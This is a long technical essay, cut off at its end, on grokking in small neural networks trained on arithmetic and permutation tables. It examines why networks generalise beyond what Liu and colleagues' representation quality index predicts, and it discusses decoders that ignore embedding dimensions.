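# Grokking: what produces generalisation beyond the quality of the learned representation

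## Grokking and the networks in which it is studied

Grokking occurs when a neural network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes these step by step until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. The network generalises if it also gives right answers on held-out examples, which are not used in training. Accuracy on the training and held-out examples usually rises at about the same time. In grokking, training accuracy reaches 100% early, while held-out accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises too, often after tens or hundreds of times as many steps. The word comes from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it means to understand something thoroughly.

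Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, gave one of the leading explanations. A network turns each input symbol into a vector, and on their account it generalises once those vectors have taken on the structure of the task. They also proposed a measure of that structure, the representation quality index. On one of their toy tasks, the networks were more accurate than the index predicted, so the structure it measures cannot fully explain generalisation. Researchers have since proposed several other mechanisms, some of which might explain the extra accuracy and some of which bear on why generalisation takes so long.

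### The original observation

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported the effect in experiments on small arithmetic tables. In their most dramatic run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but the network showed very little sign of generalisation until step 100,000, and held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to catch up. A researcher could reasonably have stopped the run at step 10,000 and concluded that the network had simply overfitted.

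That run was deliberately extreme. The team switched off weight decay, a training rule that usually speeds up generalisation, to show how late generalisation can begin. They found that long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise. With more data, the two curves moved together. On one task, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, so the delay between fitting and generalising grew.

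Reports of grokking now extend beyond arithmetic. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They found that benchmark scores started to rise some time after the model's loss on related training text had settled, and that the timing differed between groups of text. This is grokking in a looser sense, because the model saw most of its text about once and was tested on benchmarks rather than on the unseen part of the same data. The small tables are still better for studying mechanisms, because researchers can check every possible input.

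### Tables with missing entries

Such a dataset lists every equation $a \circ b = c$ for a finite set of symbols and an operation that combines any two of them into a third. The network trains on a random share of the equations, and the rest are held out. It receives the symbols as arbitrary labels. Nothing in the input marks 13 as a number or as the neighbour of 14, so the network can learn about a symbol only from the equations that contain it. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku puzzle.

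Two tasks have become standard. One is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of $a + b$ after division by a fixed number $p$, usually a prime. With $p = 97$, the table of answers has $97^2 = 9{,}409$ entries. The entry in row 60 and column 50 is 13, since $60 + 50 = 110$ and $110 - 97 = 13$. A network that guessed at random would be right about 1% of the time.

The other task is the composition of permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them. There are 120, which form the group $S_5$, so the table has 14,400 entries. Let $\sigma$ be the swap of 1 and 2, and let $\tau$ be the cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, with 4 and 5 left alone in both. The entry for $\sigma \circ \tau$ applies $\tau$ first. 1 goes to 2 and back to 1, 2 goes to 3 and stays there, and 3 goes to 1 and on to 2, so the result is the swap of 2 and 3. Applying $\sigma$ first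 gives the swap of 1 and 3 instead, so this table, unlike the table for addition, is not symmetric.

### The parts of a network and how training changes them

Each input symbol has a trainable vector, called its embedding, which starts out random. The network combines the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, and everything after this step is the decoder. The decoder outputs one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the symbol with the highest logit.

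In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide the network at a different point. They write it as $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where the encoder $\phi$ is every layer up to the last hidden one and the readout $W$ is the final linear layer, which computes logits as weighted sums of the hidden features. Their encoder therefore contains the embeddings and all of the decoder except its final layer, which is the readout. The two divisions serve different purposes and are easy to confuse, because a finding about "representations" may concern the embeddings alone or the output of many layers.

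Training needs a number that tells how wrong the network is, the loss. For classification it usually comes from two formulas. The softmax turns the logits $f_c$ into probabilities, $e^{f_c} / \sum_k e^{f_k}$. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer $y$, which works out as

$$\log \sum_k e^{f_k} - f_y.$$

At each step, the training algorithm uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, then moves the weights a short distance in that direction. The distance depends on the learning rate.

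A network can keep learning after its training accuracy reaches 100%, because accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, while the loss also depends on how far that logit is above the others. Suppose all 97 logits are zero, so that the loss is $\log 97$, about 4.57. Raising the correct logit to 1 makes the answer right, but its probability is still under 3% and the loss is 3.59. Multiplying all the logits by ten then lowers the loss to 0.004 without changing the answer. So a network can lower its loss just by raising its logit scale, the typical size of its scores, and it may still have large gradients when it classifies every training example correctly. Learning can also continue while the loss is nearly constant. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, using an unusual update rule that takes steps of fixed length,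 and singled out a window of 7,500 steps. Throughout this window, every training pair stayed correct and the loss varied by less than 8%, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

The weight norm is the overall size of the parameters, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay pulls it down by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the step as

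$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha \nabla f_t(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the learning rate, $\nabla f_t$ for the gradient of the loss and $\lambda$ for the strength of the decay. With plain gradient descent this is the same as adding a penalty on the squared weight norm to the loss. With Adam, a popular algorithm that rescales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients, the two come apart, and Loshchilov and Hutter's variant AdamW keeps the shrinkage separate so that it acts on all weights at the same rate. Most of the runs by Power and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. In the usual software convention the two multiply, so each step removes a thousandth of every weight. Compared with most other changes to the training recipe, this more than halved the amount of data the network needed.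 It helps a great deal, then, but their million-step run generalised without it.

Their network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters excluding the embeddings, which is more than enough to memorise the training answers. Even when the team replaced as many as 3,000 of those answers with wrong ones, training accuracy still reached 100%. Fitting the training set hardly requires such a network to learn the rule, so the fact that it generalises at all needs explaining.

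### The toy model

A transformer is a poor place to separate the work of the embeddings from the work of the decoder, since it also has to learn how to combine its inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore built the combination in. Their toy model computes

$$(a, b) \mapsto \mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b),$$

where $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ are the two embeddings and $\mathrm{Dec}$ is a small decoder of a few fully connected layers. The decoder's target is either the correct class, as above, or a fixed random vector assigned to each answer, in which case the loss is the squared distance from it. In the simplest version each embedding is a single number. The main task is ordinary addition of the digits 0 to 9, without any wrapping round. That gives 55 different sums, of which 45 go to training and 10 are held out.

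Adding embeddings suits any operation in which order does not matter. For example, it can represent multiplication of positive numbers if the embeddings are logarithms. It cannot work for combining permutations, because their order matters. For permutations, Liu and colleagues made each embedding a 3 × 3 matrix and multiplied the two matrices before passing the product to the decoder. They used the six permutations of three objects, which give a table of 36 entries, and split the entries into sets of 24 and 12.

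There are 55 sums rather than 100 because $i + j$ and $j + i$ are treated as one example. In a network that adds its embeddings, both orders produce the same input to the decoder, so a network that has learned one also gets the other right. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a network of this kind on 1,882 of the 9,409 entries for addition modulo 97, and counted the mirror images separately. Training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000, and held-out accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000. In between, held-out accuracy stayed around 19.9%, which they describe as near chance, although chance is 1%. The mirror images almost certainly account for the difference, because about a fifth of the held-out pairs have theirs in the training set.

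Mirrored pairs also matter in transformers, although a transformer has to learn the symmetry. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, reproduced grokking on addition modulo 97 by training on half of the table. They then changed only the split, so that $(a, b)$ and $(b, a)$ were always either both in the training set or both held out. In ten runs, held-out accuracy stayed low and grokking disappeared. The two training sets are the same size, but a random half of the table contains at least one version of about three quarters of all unordered pairs, while the mirrored split contains only half of them and so gives a network much less information about the table.

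### Four outcomes

Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder separately, along with the decoder's weight decay, and sorted the runs into four outcomes, or phases.

| Outcome | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-out accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Lag between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
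| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | does not apply |
| Confusion | no | no | does not apply |

On a map of training settings, grokking lies between comprehension and memorisation. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that grokking results from badly tuned training and can be removed by choosing better settings.

The boundaries are conventions, but they affect comparisons between results. The famous division run, which hardly generalised before step 100,000, would count as memorisation in this table. With ten held-out sums, a run has to get all ten right to exceed 90%. Manir and Rupa define the grokking delay as the number of steps between 99% training accuracy and 99% held-out accuracy. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) instead measures from when training accuracy comes within 5% of its maximum to when held-out accuracy comes within 5% of its own maximum,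 so a network that levelled off at 60% on held-out data would still have a grokking time.

### How accurate, and when

A single learning curve shows both how accurate a network becomes and when it reaches that accuracy, but these are separate questions. Similarly, according to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events, and the gaps between them can have different causes even when the learning curves look alike.

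Manir and Rupa trained a network five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. Four runs passed 99% accuracy on held-out pairs, after delays ranging from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, so one run can take ten times longer than another to generalise and still reach the same high accuracy. The fifth had not generalised when training stopped at 400,000 steps, and it is unclear whether it would have done so with more training. A limit on the number of steps can therefore make a difference in timing look like a difference in accuracy.

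The shortfall that Liu and colleagues found is the difference between a trained network's accuracy and the accuracy its embeddings can account for. This measure does not take into account when the network began to generalise, which has been the subject of most work on grokking since then. A mechanism that makes a network generalise 100,000 steps earlier may leave its final accuracy unchanged, and a decoder that gets extra examples right may do so early or late.

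## The representation quality index and the accuracy it does not predict

Liu and colleagues needed an exact definition of structure to work out how much accuracy a network's embeddings can account for. Their definition relies on the toy model's decoder receiving only the sum of two embeddings. Suppose the network has fitted the training example 6 + 8, and the embeddings of 5 and 9 have the same sum as those of 6 and 8. The decoder then gets the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so it gives the same output, and the network is right about 5 + 9 without having trained on it.

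### Parallelograms and predicted accuracy

Four embeddings related in this way form a parallelogram, because the step from $\mathbf{E}_6$ to $\mathbf{E}_5$ is the same as the step from $\mathbf{E}_9$ to $\mathbf{E}_8$. In general, write $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ for the sum of $\mathbf{E}_i$ and $\mathbf{E}_j$. Then $(i, j, m, n)$ is a parallelogram if

$$|\mathbf{x}_{ij} - \mathbf{x}_{mn}| \le \delta,$$

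where $\delta$ is a small tolerance for numerical error, 0.01 in the addition experiments. Only parallelograms with $i + j = m + n$ help. If two training pairs with different answers had the same sum of embeddings, the decoder would need to give two outputs for one input, and the network could not fit its training set.

The representation quality index (RQI) is the share of the useful equalities that the embeddings satisfy:

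$$\mathrm{RQI}(\mathbf{R}) = \frac{|P(\mathbf{R})|}{|P_0|}.$$

Here $\mathbf{R}$ stands for the whole set of embeddings, $P_0$ for all the equalities the task requires, and $P(\mathbf{R})$ for those that hold within the tolerance. The digits 0 to 9 require 70 equalities. Embeddings spaced evenly along a straight line, $\mathbf{E}_k = \mathbf{a} + k\mathbf{b}$, satisfy all of them, so their RQI is 1, while random embeddings almost certainly satisfy none.

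RQI depends on the embeddings alone. Predicted accuracy also depends on the training set $D$. To compute it, Liu and colleagues start with the training pairs and add every held-out pair that forms a parallelogram with one of them:

$$\overline{D} = D \cup \{(i,j) : (i,j,m,n) \in P(\mathbf{R}) \text{ for some } (m,n) \in D\}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} = \frac{|\overline{D}|}{|D_0|},$$

where $D_0$ is the full dataset. Since the training pairs count too, a network whose embeddings have no structure at all still has a predicted accuracy equal to its training fraction.

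The digits 0 to 3 are enough to show how the representation quality index and the accuracy behave. They give ten unordered pairs and three equalities between pairs with the same sum: $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_2 = 2\mathbf{E}_1$, $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_3 = \mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_2$ and $\mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_3 = 2\mathbf{E}_2$.

| Embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Held-out pairs | RQI | Predicted accuracy |
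|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | (1,1), (0,3), (2,2) | 1 | 10/10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 5 | (1,1), (0,3), (2,2) | 1/3 | 8/10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | (0,0), (0,1), (2,3), (3,3) | 1 | 6/10 |

With $\mathbf{E}_k = k$ and (1,1), (0,3) and (2,2) held out, each held-out pair has the same embedding sum as a trained pair: (1,1) matches (0,2), (0,3) matches (1,2), and (2,2) matches (1,3). Moving the embedding of 3 to 5 breaks the last two equalities. Even perfect embeddings don't guarantee accuracy on held-out pairs, because the answers 0, 1, 5 and 6 each come from a single pair. If one of those pairs is held out, no parallelogram connects it to a trained pair.

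The index suits ordinary addition much better than addition modulo $p$, the usual test for grokking. Because modular addition wraps round, an RQI of 1 would require every step from $\mathbf{E}_k$ to $\mathbf{E}_{k+1}$ to be the same, including the step from the last symbol back to 0. These steps add up to zero, so each would be zero and all the embeddings would coincide. No usable embedding for modular addition can therefore have an RQI of 1. In the transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53, the embeddings formed a circle, so the decoder had to do more of the computation.

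### From training pairs to structure

To explain why training would produce parallelograms, Liu and colleagues begin with an idealised network that has zero training loss and an injective decoder, which never maps two different inputs to the same output. If (0,2) and (1,1) are both in the training set, the decoder has to give the same output for both, which is possible only if $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_2 = 2\mathbf{E}_1$. In such a network, the embeddings of any two training pairs with the same answer must therefore form a parallelogram.

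Real embeddings move towards such an arrangement gradually. To describe the movement, Liu and colleagues replaced the training loss with a simpler "effective loss":

$$\ell_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{Z_0}\,\frac{1}{|P_0(D)|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n) \in P_0(D)} |\mathbf{x}_{ij} - \mathbf{x}_{mn}|^2, \qquad Z_0 = \sum_k |\mathbf{E}_k|^2.$$

The sum runs over $P_0(D)$, the equalities between training pairs. As before, $\mathbf{x}_{ij}$ is the sum of two embeddings, now shifted and rescaled to a standard centre and spread before they are added. Each term works like a spring that pulls two sums together. Dividing by $Z_0$ keeps the loss the same when all the embeddings are multiplied by a constant, so following the gradient never changes their overall size. Otherwise, the embeddings could satisfy every equality by shrinking to a single point.

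The decoder does not appear in this formula. Liu and colleagues justify leaving it out by using a linear decoder, where two inputs with the same target attract each other with a force proportional to the distance between them. The constant of proportionality stays fixed only if the decoder changes far more slowly than the embeddings. A fast decoder can fit the training pairs before the embeddings have moved much, which the effective theory cannot represent.

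The effective loss reaches zero when all the equalities between training pairs hold. For the digits 0 to 9 and one-dimensional embeddings, these are linear equations in ten unknowns. Two degrees of freedom always remain, because shifting or stretching the whole arrangement breaks no equality. Eight independent equations therefore force the embeddings into an evenly spaced line. Some equations follow from others. With four symbols, adding $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_2 = 2\mathbf{E}_1$ to $\mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_3 = 2\mathbf{E}_2$ gives $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_3 = \mathbf{E}_1 + \mathbf{E}_2$, so a network can acquire a parallelogram that no two training pairs impose directly.

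Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random training set determines the line, and found that the probability rises steeply around a training fraction of 0.4, or 22 of the 55 pairs. A rough count makes this figure plausible. On average, a random set of 22 pairs contains about 11 of the 70 equalities, somewhat more than the eight needed, while a set of 17 contains between six and seven. Around the same fraction, trained networks also began to reach an RQI above 0.95 within 10,000 steps.

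The theory also predicts how long the embeddings take to line up. Close to the solution, departures from the line decay exponentially, the slowest at a rate $\lambda_3$, the third-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the effective loss. (The two smallest are zero and correspond to shifting and stretching.) The number of steps is proportional to $1/(\lambda_3 \eta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the embeddings. More training data adds springs and on average increases $\lambda_3$, so structure forms sooner. Measured times followed this trend, though not the exact values. The theory predicts the time from the start of training to good embeddings, which is different from the grokking delay. The effective loss does not represent a network that has fitted its training set but not yet generalised.

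### How general is a threshold of 0.4?

The threshold of 0.4 is for a small table. For the numbers 0 to 19, the same rough count gives 615 equalities, of which 18 independent ones are enough, so the threshold should fall by about half. Liu and colleagues note that 0.4 agrees with the results of Power and colleagues, but those results came from much larger tables, where Liu and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect the same fraction.

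Other networks have generalised from a smaller fraction of the table. Manir and Rupa used 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a small transformer trained on 30% of the table modulo 113 reached full accuracy on the rest. The amount of data needed depends on the network as well as the task. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger models grok from smaller training sets.

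The amount of data a model needs to generalise also depends on the stage of training. *Why Do You Grok?*, by Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, studies models that treat the symbols as interchangeable labels. Early in training, while the hidden features have barely changed, no such model can come close to solving modular addition unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all possible pairs. Once the features change, some networks can generalise from substantially fewer pairs.

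Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, approached the threshold by counting information. Their networks had to decide whether a relation, such as "equal modulo 3", holds between two symbols. If $b$ bits describe the relation and each example reveals one of them at random, then $m$ examples reveal a fraction

$$f(m) \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)^m.$$

For "equal modulo 3" on 30 symbols, $b$ is about 48, so reaching 90% takes roughly 110 of the 900 pairs, or 12%. The networks Baek and colleagues trained followed the theoretical curve but rose somewhat later. Examples carry overlapping information, and a network also needs some of its data to learn what kind of relation it is. They call this second requirement the inductive gap.

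### The upper bounds and the belief behind them

Liu and colleagues use the same equations to derive upper bounds on RQI and on predicted accuracy for any training set. They take the equalities between training pairs, add all those that follow from them, and compute what RQI and predicted accuracy would be if the embeddings satisfied exactly these equalities. No trained network should do better, provided that every parallelogram in its embeddings is caused by the training set. They call this assumption the Alexander Principle and describe it as a belief rather than a strict argument. They allow for rare exceptions, such as a network that happens to start near the right weights.

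In the four-symbol example with (1,1), (0,3) and (2,2) held out, the seven training pairs all have different answers. They therefore impose no equalities, so the bound on RQI is 0 and the bound on predicted accuracy is 7/10, yet evenly spaced embeddings would give 1 and 10/10. Both sets of numbers are correct because predicted accuracy is calculated from whatever embeddings are given, while the bounds concern which embeddings training could be expected to produce. To find evenly spaced embeddings from this training set, a network would need luck, or some bias towards even spacing that the effective theory leaves out.

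In the addition experiments, trained networks stayed within the bounds, usually well below them, even with training settings chosen to favour good embeddings. The bounds do not limit true accuracy, because a decoder can give the right answer for a sum that matches no trained sum. Real decoders are also rarely injective, since many different inputs can share the same highest logit.

### Agreement in one dimension

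Liu and colleagues trained networks to add the digits 0 to 9 with one-dimensional embeddings, using different fractions of the data and many random seeds. Predicted accuracy agreed closely with true accuracy across runs, although this was not guaranteed.

Part of the agreement is automatic, because both figures include the training pairs. For a network that has fitted 45 of the 55 pairs, both must lie between 0.82 and 1 whatever its embeddings look like. The runs with smaller training sets are more informative because the two figures had much more room to differ.

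RQI itself tracks accuracy more loosely. In an example with the digits 0 to 10 and two-dimensional embeddings, Liu and colleagues show a network with an RQI of 0 that got 10% of its held-out pairs right, and one with an RQI of 0.6 that got 90%. The index can be well below the accuracy because a held-out pair needs to match only one training pair, so many equalities can fail without making an answer wrong.

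Liu and colleagues did not expect predicted accuracy to match actual accuracy as closely when embeddings have more dimensions. Embeddings might form a perfect line in one dimension and be random in the others. The RQI would then be near 0, but the network could still generalise if its decoder ignored the random dimensions.

### The permutation experiment

They then made the same comparison on $S_3$, the group of six permutations of three objects, using the version of the toy model that multiplies 3 × 3 matrices. Because the multiplication is built in, the network has to learn only the matrices and the decoder. The counterpart of a parallelogram is now

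$$\|\mathbf{E}_a\mathbf{E}_b - \mathbf{E}_c\mathbf{E}_d\|_F^2 \le \delta,$$

where the left side adds up the squared differences between the nine entries of the two products. Each of the six answers occurs six times in the table of 36, so the task requires 90 equalities.

New equalities are harder to deduce here than in addition, where two known parallelograms can yield a third. With matrices, the order of multiplication gets in the way, and it takes three:

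$$\mathbf{E}_a\mathbf{E}_d = \mathbf{E}_b\mathbf{E}_c, \qquad \mathbf{E}_f\mathbf{E}_c = \mathbf{E}_e\mathbf{E}_d, \qquad \mathbf{E}_e\mathbf{E}_h = \mathbf{E}_f\mathbf{E}_g$$

together imply $\mathbf{E}_a\mathbf{E}_h = \mathbf{E}_b\mathbf{E}_g$. The deduction also divides by some of the matrices, so it fails if training produces matrices without an inverse.

Liu and colleagues ran 11 random seeds at each training fraction. RQI rose with the amount of data, and the number of steps needed to reach an RQI above 0.95 showed a transition near a fraction of 0.5, or 18 examples. This transition is for the fastest run at each fraction, whereas the 0.4 for addition is for the median run, so the difference between the two tasks may be larger than 0.1. Training clearly gave the matrices some structure, since the six permutations formed a hexagon in one two-dimensional projection.

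This time predicted accuracy was only a lower bound on true accuracy. Liu and colleagues inferred that "there must be some generalization mechanism beyond RQI", but did not test what it might be. They showed the comparison as a scatter plot and did not report how far true accuracy exceeded the prediction on average.

### How much the excess proves

Predicted accuracy should be a lower bound on true accuracy even if nothing interesting is going on. If a network has fitted its training set and the equalities are exact, it must be right about every pair that counts towards predicted accuracy. It may also be right about some of the other pairs, which would raise true accuracy above the prediction. True accuracy can fall below the prediction only if the fit is imperfect or the tolerance is too generous. We therefore learn very little from excess accuracy being positive, and what matters is its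 size.

Guessing alone produces a noticeable excess on a table this small. Take a network that has memorised half of the table and has no parallelograms. Its predicted accuracy is 0.5. If it guesses evenly among the six answers on the other 18 examples, its expected true accuracy is

$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{6} \approx 0.583,$$

and the chance that at least one guess is right is 96%. More generally, guessing adds about $(1 - \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}})/6$. Luck makes this vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the example, but over 11 runs the average would be steady to within 0.013 or so. Comparing the average excess with this baseline would be a cheap first test of whether there is anything to explain.

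Baek and colleagues later built such a correction into their own theory. Where $f$ is the share of pairs that can be inferred from the training data and $p_*$ is the chance of guessing the rest correctly, they predict an accuracy of

$$f + \max(p_*, 1 - p_*)\,(1 - f).$$

With yes-or-no answers, the correction for guessing is too large to leave out, because guessing gets at least half of the remaining pairs right. The upper limit comes from the training data, so it does not replace a prediction made from the embeddings, but the same correction would apply to both.

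Baek and colleagues also point out that training data can carry some information about pairs that cannot be fully inferred. In the table for $S_3$, every permutation appears exactly once in each row and each column. Someone who knew only this rule and saw half of the table could rule out most of the wrong answers and would guess more than half of the held-out entries correctly. Whether a network learns anything like this rule is an open question. If one did, the result would be real generalisation that RQI would not count.

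The tolerance can create an excess from a small change in the embeddings. In the earlier example of four symbols with (1,1), (0,3) and (2,2) held out, if the embeddings are 0, 1, 2 and 3.02, the sums for (0,3) and (1,2) are 3.02 and 3. These differ by more than 0.01, as do the sums for (1,3) and (2,2). RQI falls from 1 to 1/3 and predicted accuracy from 10/10 to 8/10. Any reasonably smooth decoder would still get all ten pairs right, so the network would show an excess of 0.2 that is entirely due to its embeddings. For permutations, Liu and colleagues give no value for the tolerance, which applies to a squared distance. A tolerance of 0.01 would then allow a total distance of 0.1, so the two experiments may not be equally strict.

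*MatrixNet* (2025) avoids the cut-off by using a graded measure. It describes networks that learn matrices for group elements, and measures how far these matrices are from obeying the group's defining relations. For the braid group on three strands, the only such relation is $\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma_1 = \sigma_2\sigma_1\sigma_2$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two basic crossings. Across four versions of the network, lower error on this relation went with better generalisation to longer sequences of crossings. Four versions are few, but the result suggests that the quality of the matrices is important for groups where the order of multiplication matters, and that a share of equalities above a threshold is a crude measure of that quality.

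The number of dimensions is probably the most serious problem. Two products are equal only if all nine entries match, while the decoder needs to distinguish only six answers and may ignore much of its input. Liu and colleagues had already said that their index would be too strict in this situation, so its failure here is weak evidence for a new mechanism. The embeddings may well contain the structure that produces the extra correct answers, in a form that RQI does not count. The experiment establishes only that exact matches between products, together with memorised training examples, do not account for every correct answer.

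The timing of the measurement could also matter, since a network's accuracy can settle before its embeddings do. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that a measure of the embeddings' complexity was three to five times its final value at the moment of generalisation. A run that ended soon after generalising could therefore have a low RQI just because its embeddings had not yet settled.

The comparison with addition does not identify the cause either, because the two experiments differ in the task, the number of dimensions, the way the network combines its inputs and the size of the dataset. Training the addition network with nine-dimensional embeddings would show whether the extra dimensions alone can produce the excess.

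A larger group would remove most of the effect of guessing. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses $S_5$, which has 120 permutations, and trains on 40% of the table, leaving 8,640 pairs for testing. Guessing on those pairs adds only 0.005 to accuracy on the whole table. Networks can learn the task, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024) describes the circuits some of them use. If the matrix version of the toy model were ten percentage points more accurate on $S_5$ than its embeddings predicted, guessing could not explain the difference, but a strict tolerance or unused dimensions still could.

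## What the decoder adds to the embeddings

A decoder can give the same answer for two sums of embeddings that are much too far apart for the representation quality index to count as equal. A network can therefore be right about a held-out pair whose sum matches no training sum. This is the most direct way for a network to be more accurate than its embeddings predict, and it could explain the excess on $S_3$.

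Liu and colleagues saw decoders merge different sums in this way, though only for training pairs. Using the digits 0 to 3, they trained networks on the six pairs with the answers 2, 3 and 4. Two pairs share each answer, so a network with an injective decoder could fit them only if the two embedding sums for each answer were equal. The trained networks produced every possible set of these three equalities, from all to none. If a network fits the pairs although $\mathbf{E}_0 + \mathbf{E}_2$ differs from $2\mathbf{E}_1$, its decoder must give the answer 2 for two different inputs. More equalities held when the embeddings had ten times the learning rate of the decoder than when the ratio was reversed.

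Merging two training pairs takes only memorisation, because their labels match. Excess accuracy requires more than memorisation, because the decoder has to merge a held-out sum with the right training sum without a label to identify the match.

### Dimensions that the decoder ignores

Liu and colleagues' suggestion that a decoder might ignore random dimensions is easy to check with numbers. Take the digits 0 to 3 again, with the embeddings

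$$\mathbf{E}_0 = (0,0), \quad \mathbf{E}_1 = (1,3), \quad \mathbf{E}_2 = (2,1), \quad \mathbf{E}_3 = (3,7).$$

The first coordinates are evenly spaced and the second are arbitrary. Hold out (1,1), (0,3) and (2,2), and train on the other seven pairs.

| Answer | Training pair and its sum | Held-out pair and its sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0,2): (2, 1) | (1,1): (2, 6) |
| 3 | (1,2): (3, 4) | (0,3): (3, 7) |
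| 4 | (1,3): (4, 10) | (2,2): (4, 2) |

The two sums differ in every row, so RQI is 0 and predicted accuracy is 7/10. But a decoder that reads only the first coordinate of each sum gets all ten pairs right, because that coordinate is the answer. This is an excess of 0.3 over the predicted accuracy.

These embeddings do not guarantee that result, because the seven training sums also have seven different second coordinates, and a decoder could fit the training set from those alone. The held-out pair (1,1) would then fall at 6, halfway between the values for the answers 3 and 5, and nothing would lead the decoder to answer 2. A decoder that gives each new sum the answer of the nearest training sum gets all three held-out pairs wrong. The same embeddings and training set can therefore give a true accuracy of 0.7 or 1, depending on the decoder.

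A simple enough decoder has to generalise here. Suppose it computes a weighted sum $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ of the two coordinates and must output the number $i + j$. The pair (0,1) requires $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, and the pair (0,2) requires $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The only solution is $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so two training pairs are enough to make the decoder ignore the second coordinate. The decoders that Liu and colleagues used have several layers and many more weights, so more than one solution fits the training set, and something else about training has to favour the simpler one.

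Weight decay on the decoder may contribute to generalisation beyond the quality of the embeddings. In Liu and colleagues' transformer, which had 256-dimensional embeddings, it made generalisation happen much earlier, but it did not do so in their toy model with one-dimensional embeddings. They conjecture that the number of dimensions causes the difference, which is plausible because a one-dimensional embedding has no spare dimensions. However, the comparison only concerns timing and does not show that weight decay raises a network's final accuracy.

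Once a decoder ignores a dimension, training no longer brings order to it. Liu and colleagues' derivation of the effective loss shows why. For a linear decoder with weight matrix $\mathbf{A}$, the difference $\mathbf{r}$ between two inputs with the same target changes as

$$\frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt} = -\eta\,\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{r},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the embeddings. If $\mathbf{A}$ reads only the first coordinate, the right-hand side is zero in the second, and nothing pulls the two sums together there. The effective theory replaces $\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{A}$ with the identity matrix, which is roughly correct for a freshly initialised decoder and treats all dimensions alike. In a real network, a decoder that has learned to ignore some dimensions can leave them disordered indefinitely, and RQI will stay low however well the network performs.

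Trained networks seem to use few of their dimensions. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, then projected its embeddings onto their leading principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The first few components were enough for 99% accuracy.

In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found a related change in the layer after the embeddings. They trained fully connected networks on modular arithmetic and tracked the rank of each weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it uses. The rank of the embeddings hardly changed. The rank of the next layer fell early in training, levelled off, and fell again as the network grokked. We would expect this pattern if the decoder drops dimensions that the embeddings keep. However, the link to generalisation is loose. Under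 one training rule, the ranks kept changing after the network had generalised, and AlquBoj and colleagues conclude that rank alone does not capture the onset of grokking.

Liu and colleagues also projected the initial embeddings onto the principal components of the final ones. Part of the final circle was already visible, which they take as a hint that training prunes unneeded dimensions more than it builds new structure. I would expect some resemblance anyway, because the final embeddings, and therefore their principal components, retain traces of the random starting values. But a decoder can find useful structure in random vectors, and the case of frozen embeddings shows why.

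### Regions that share an answer

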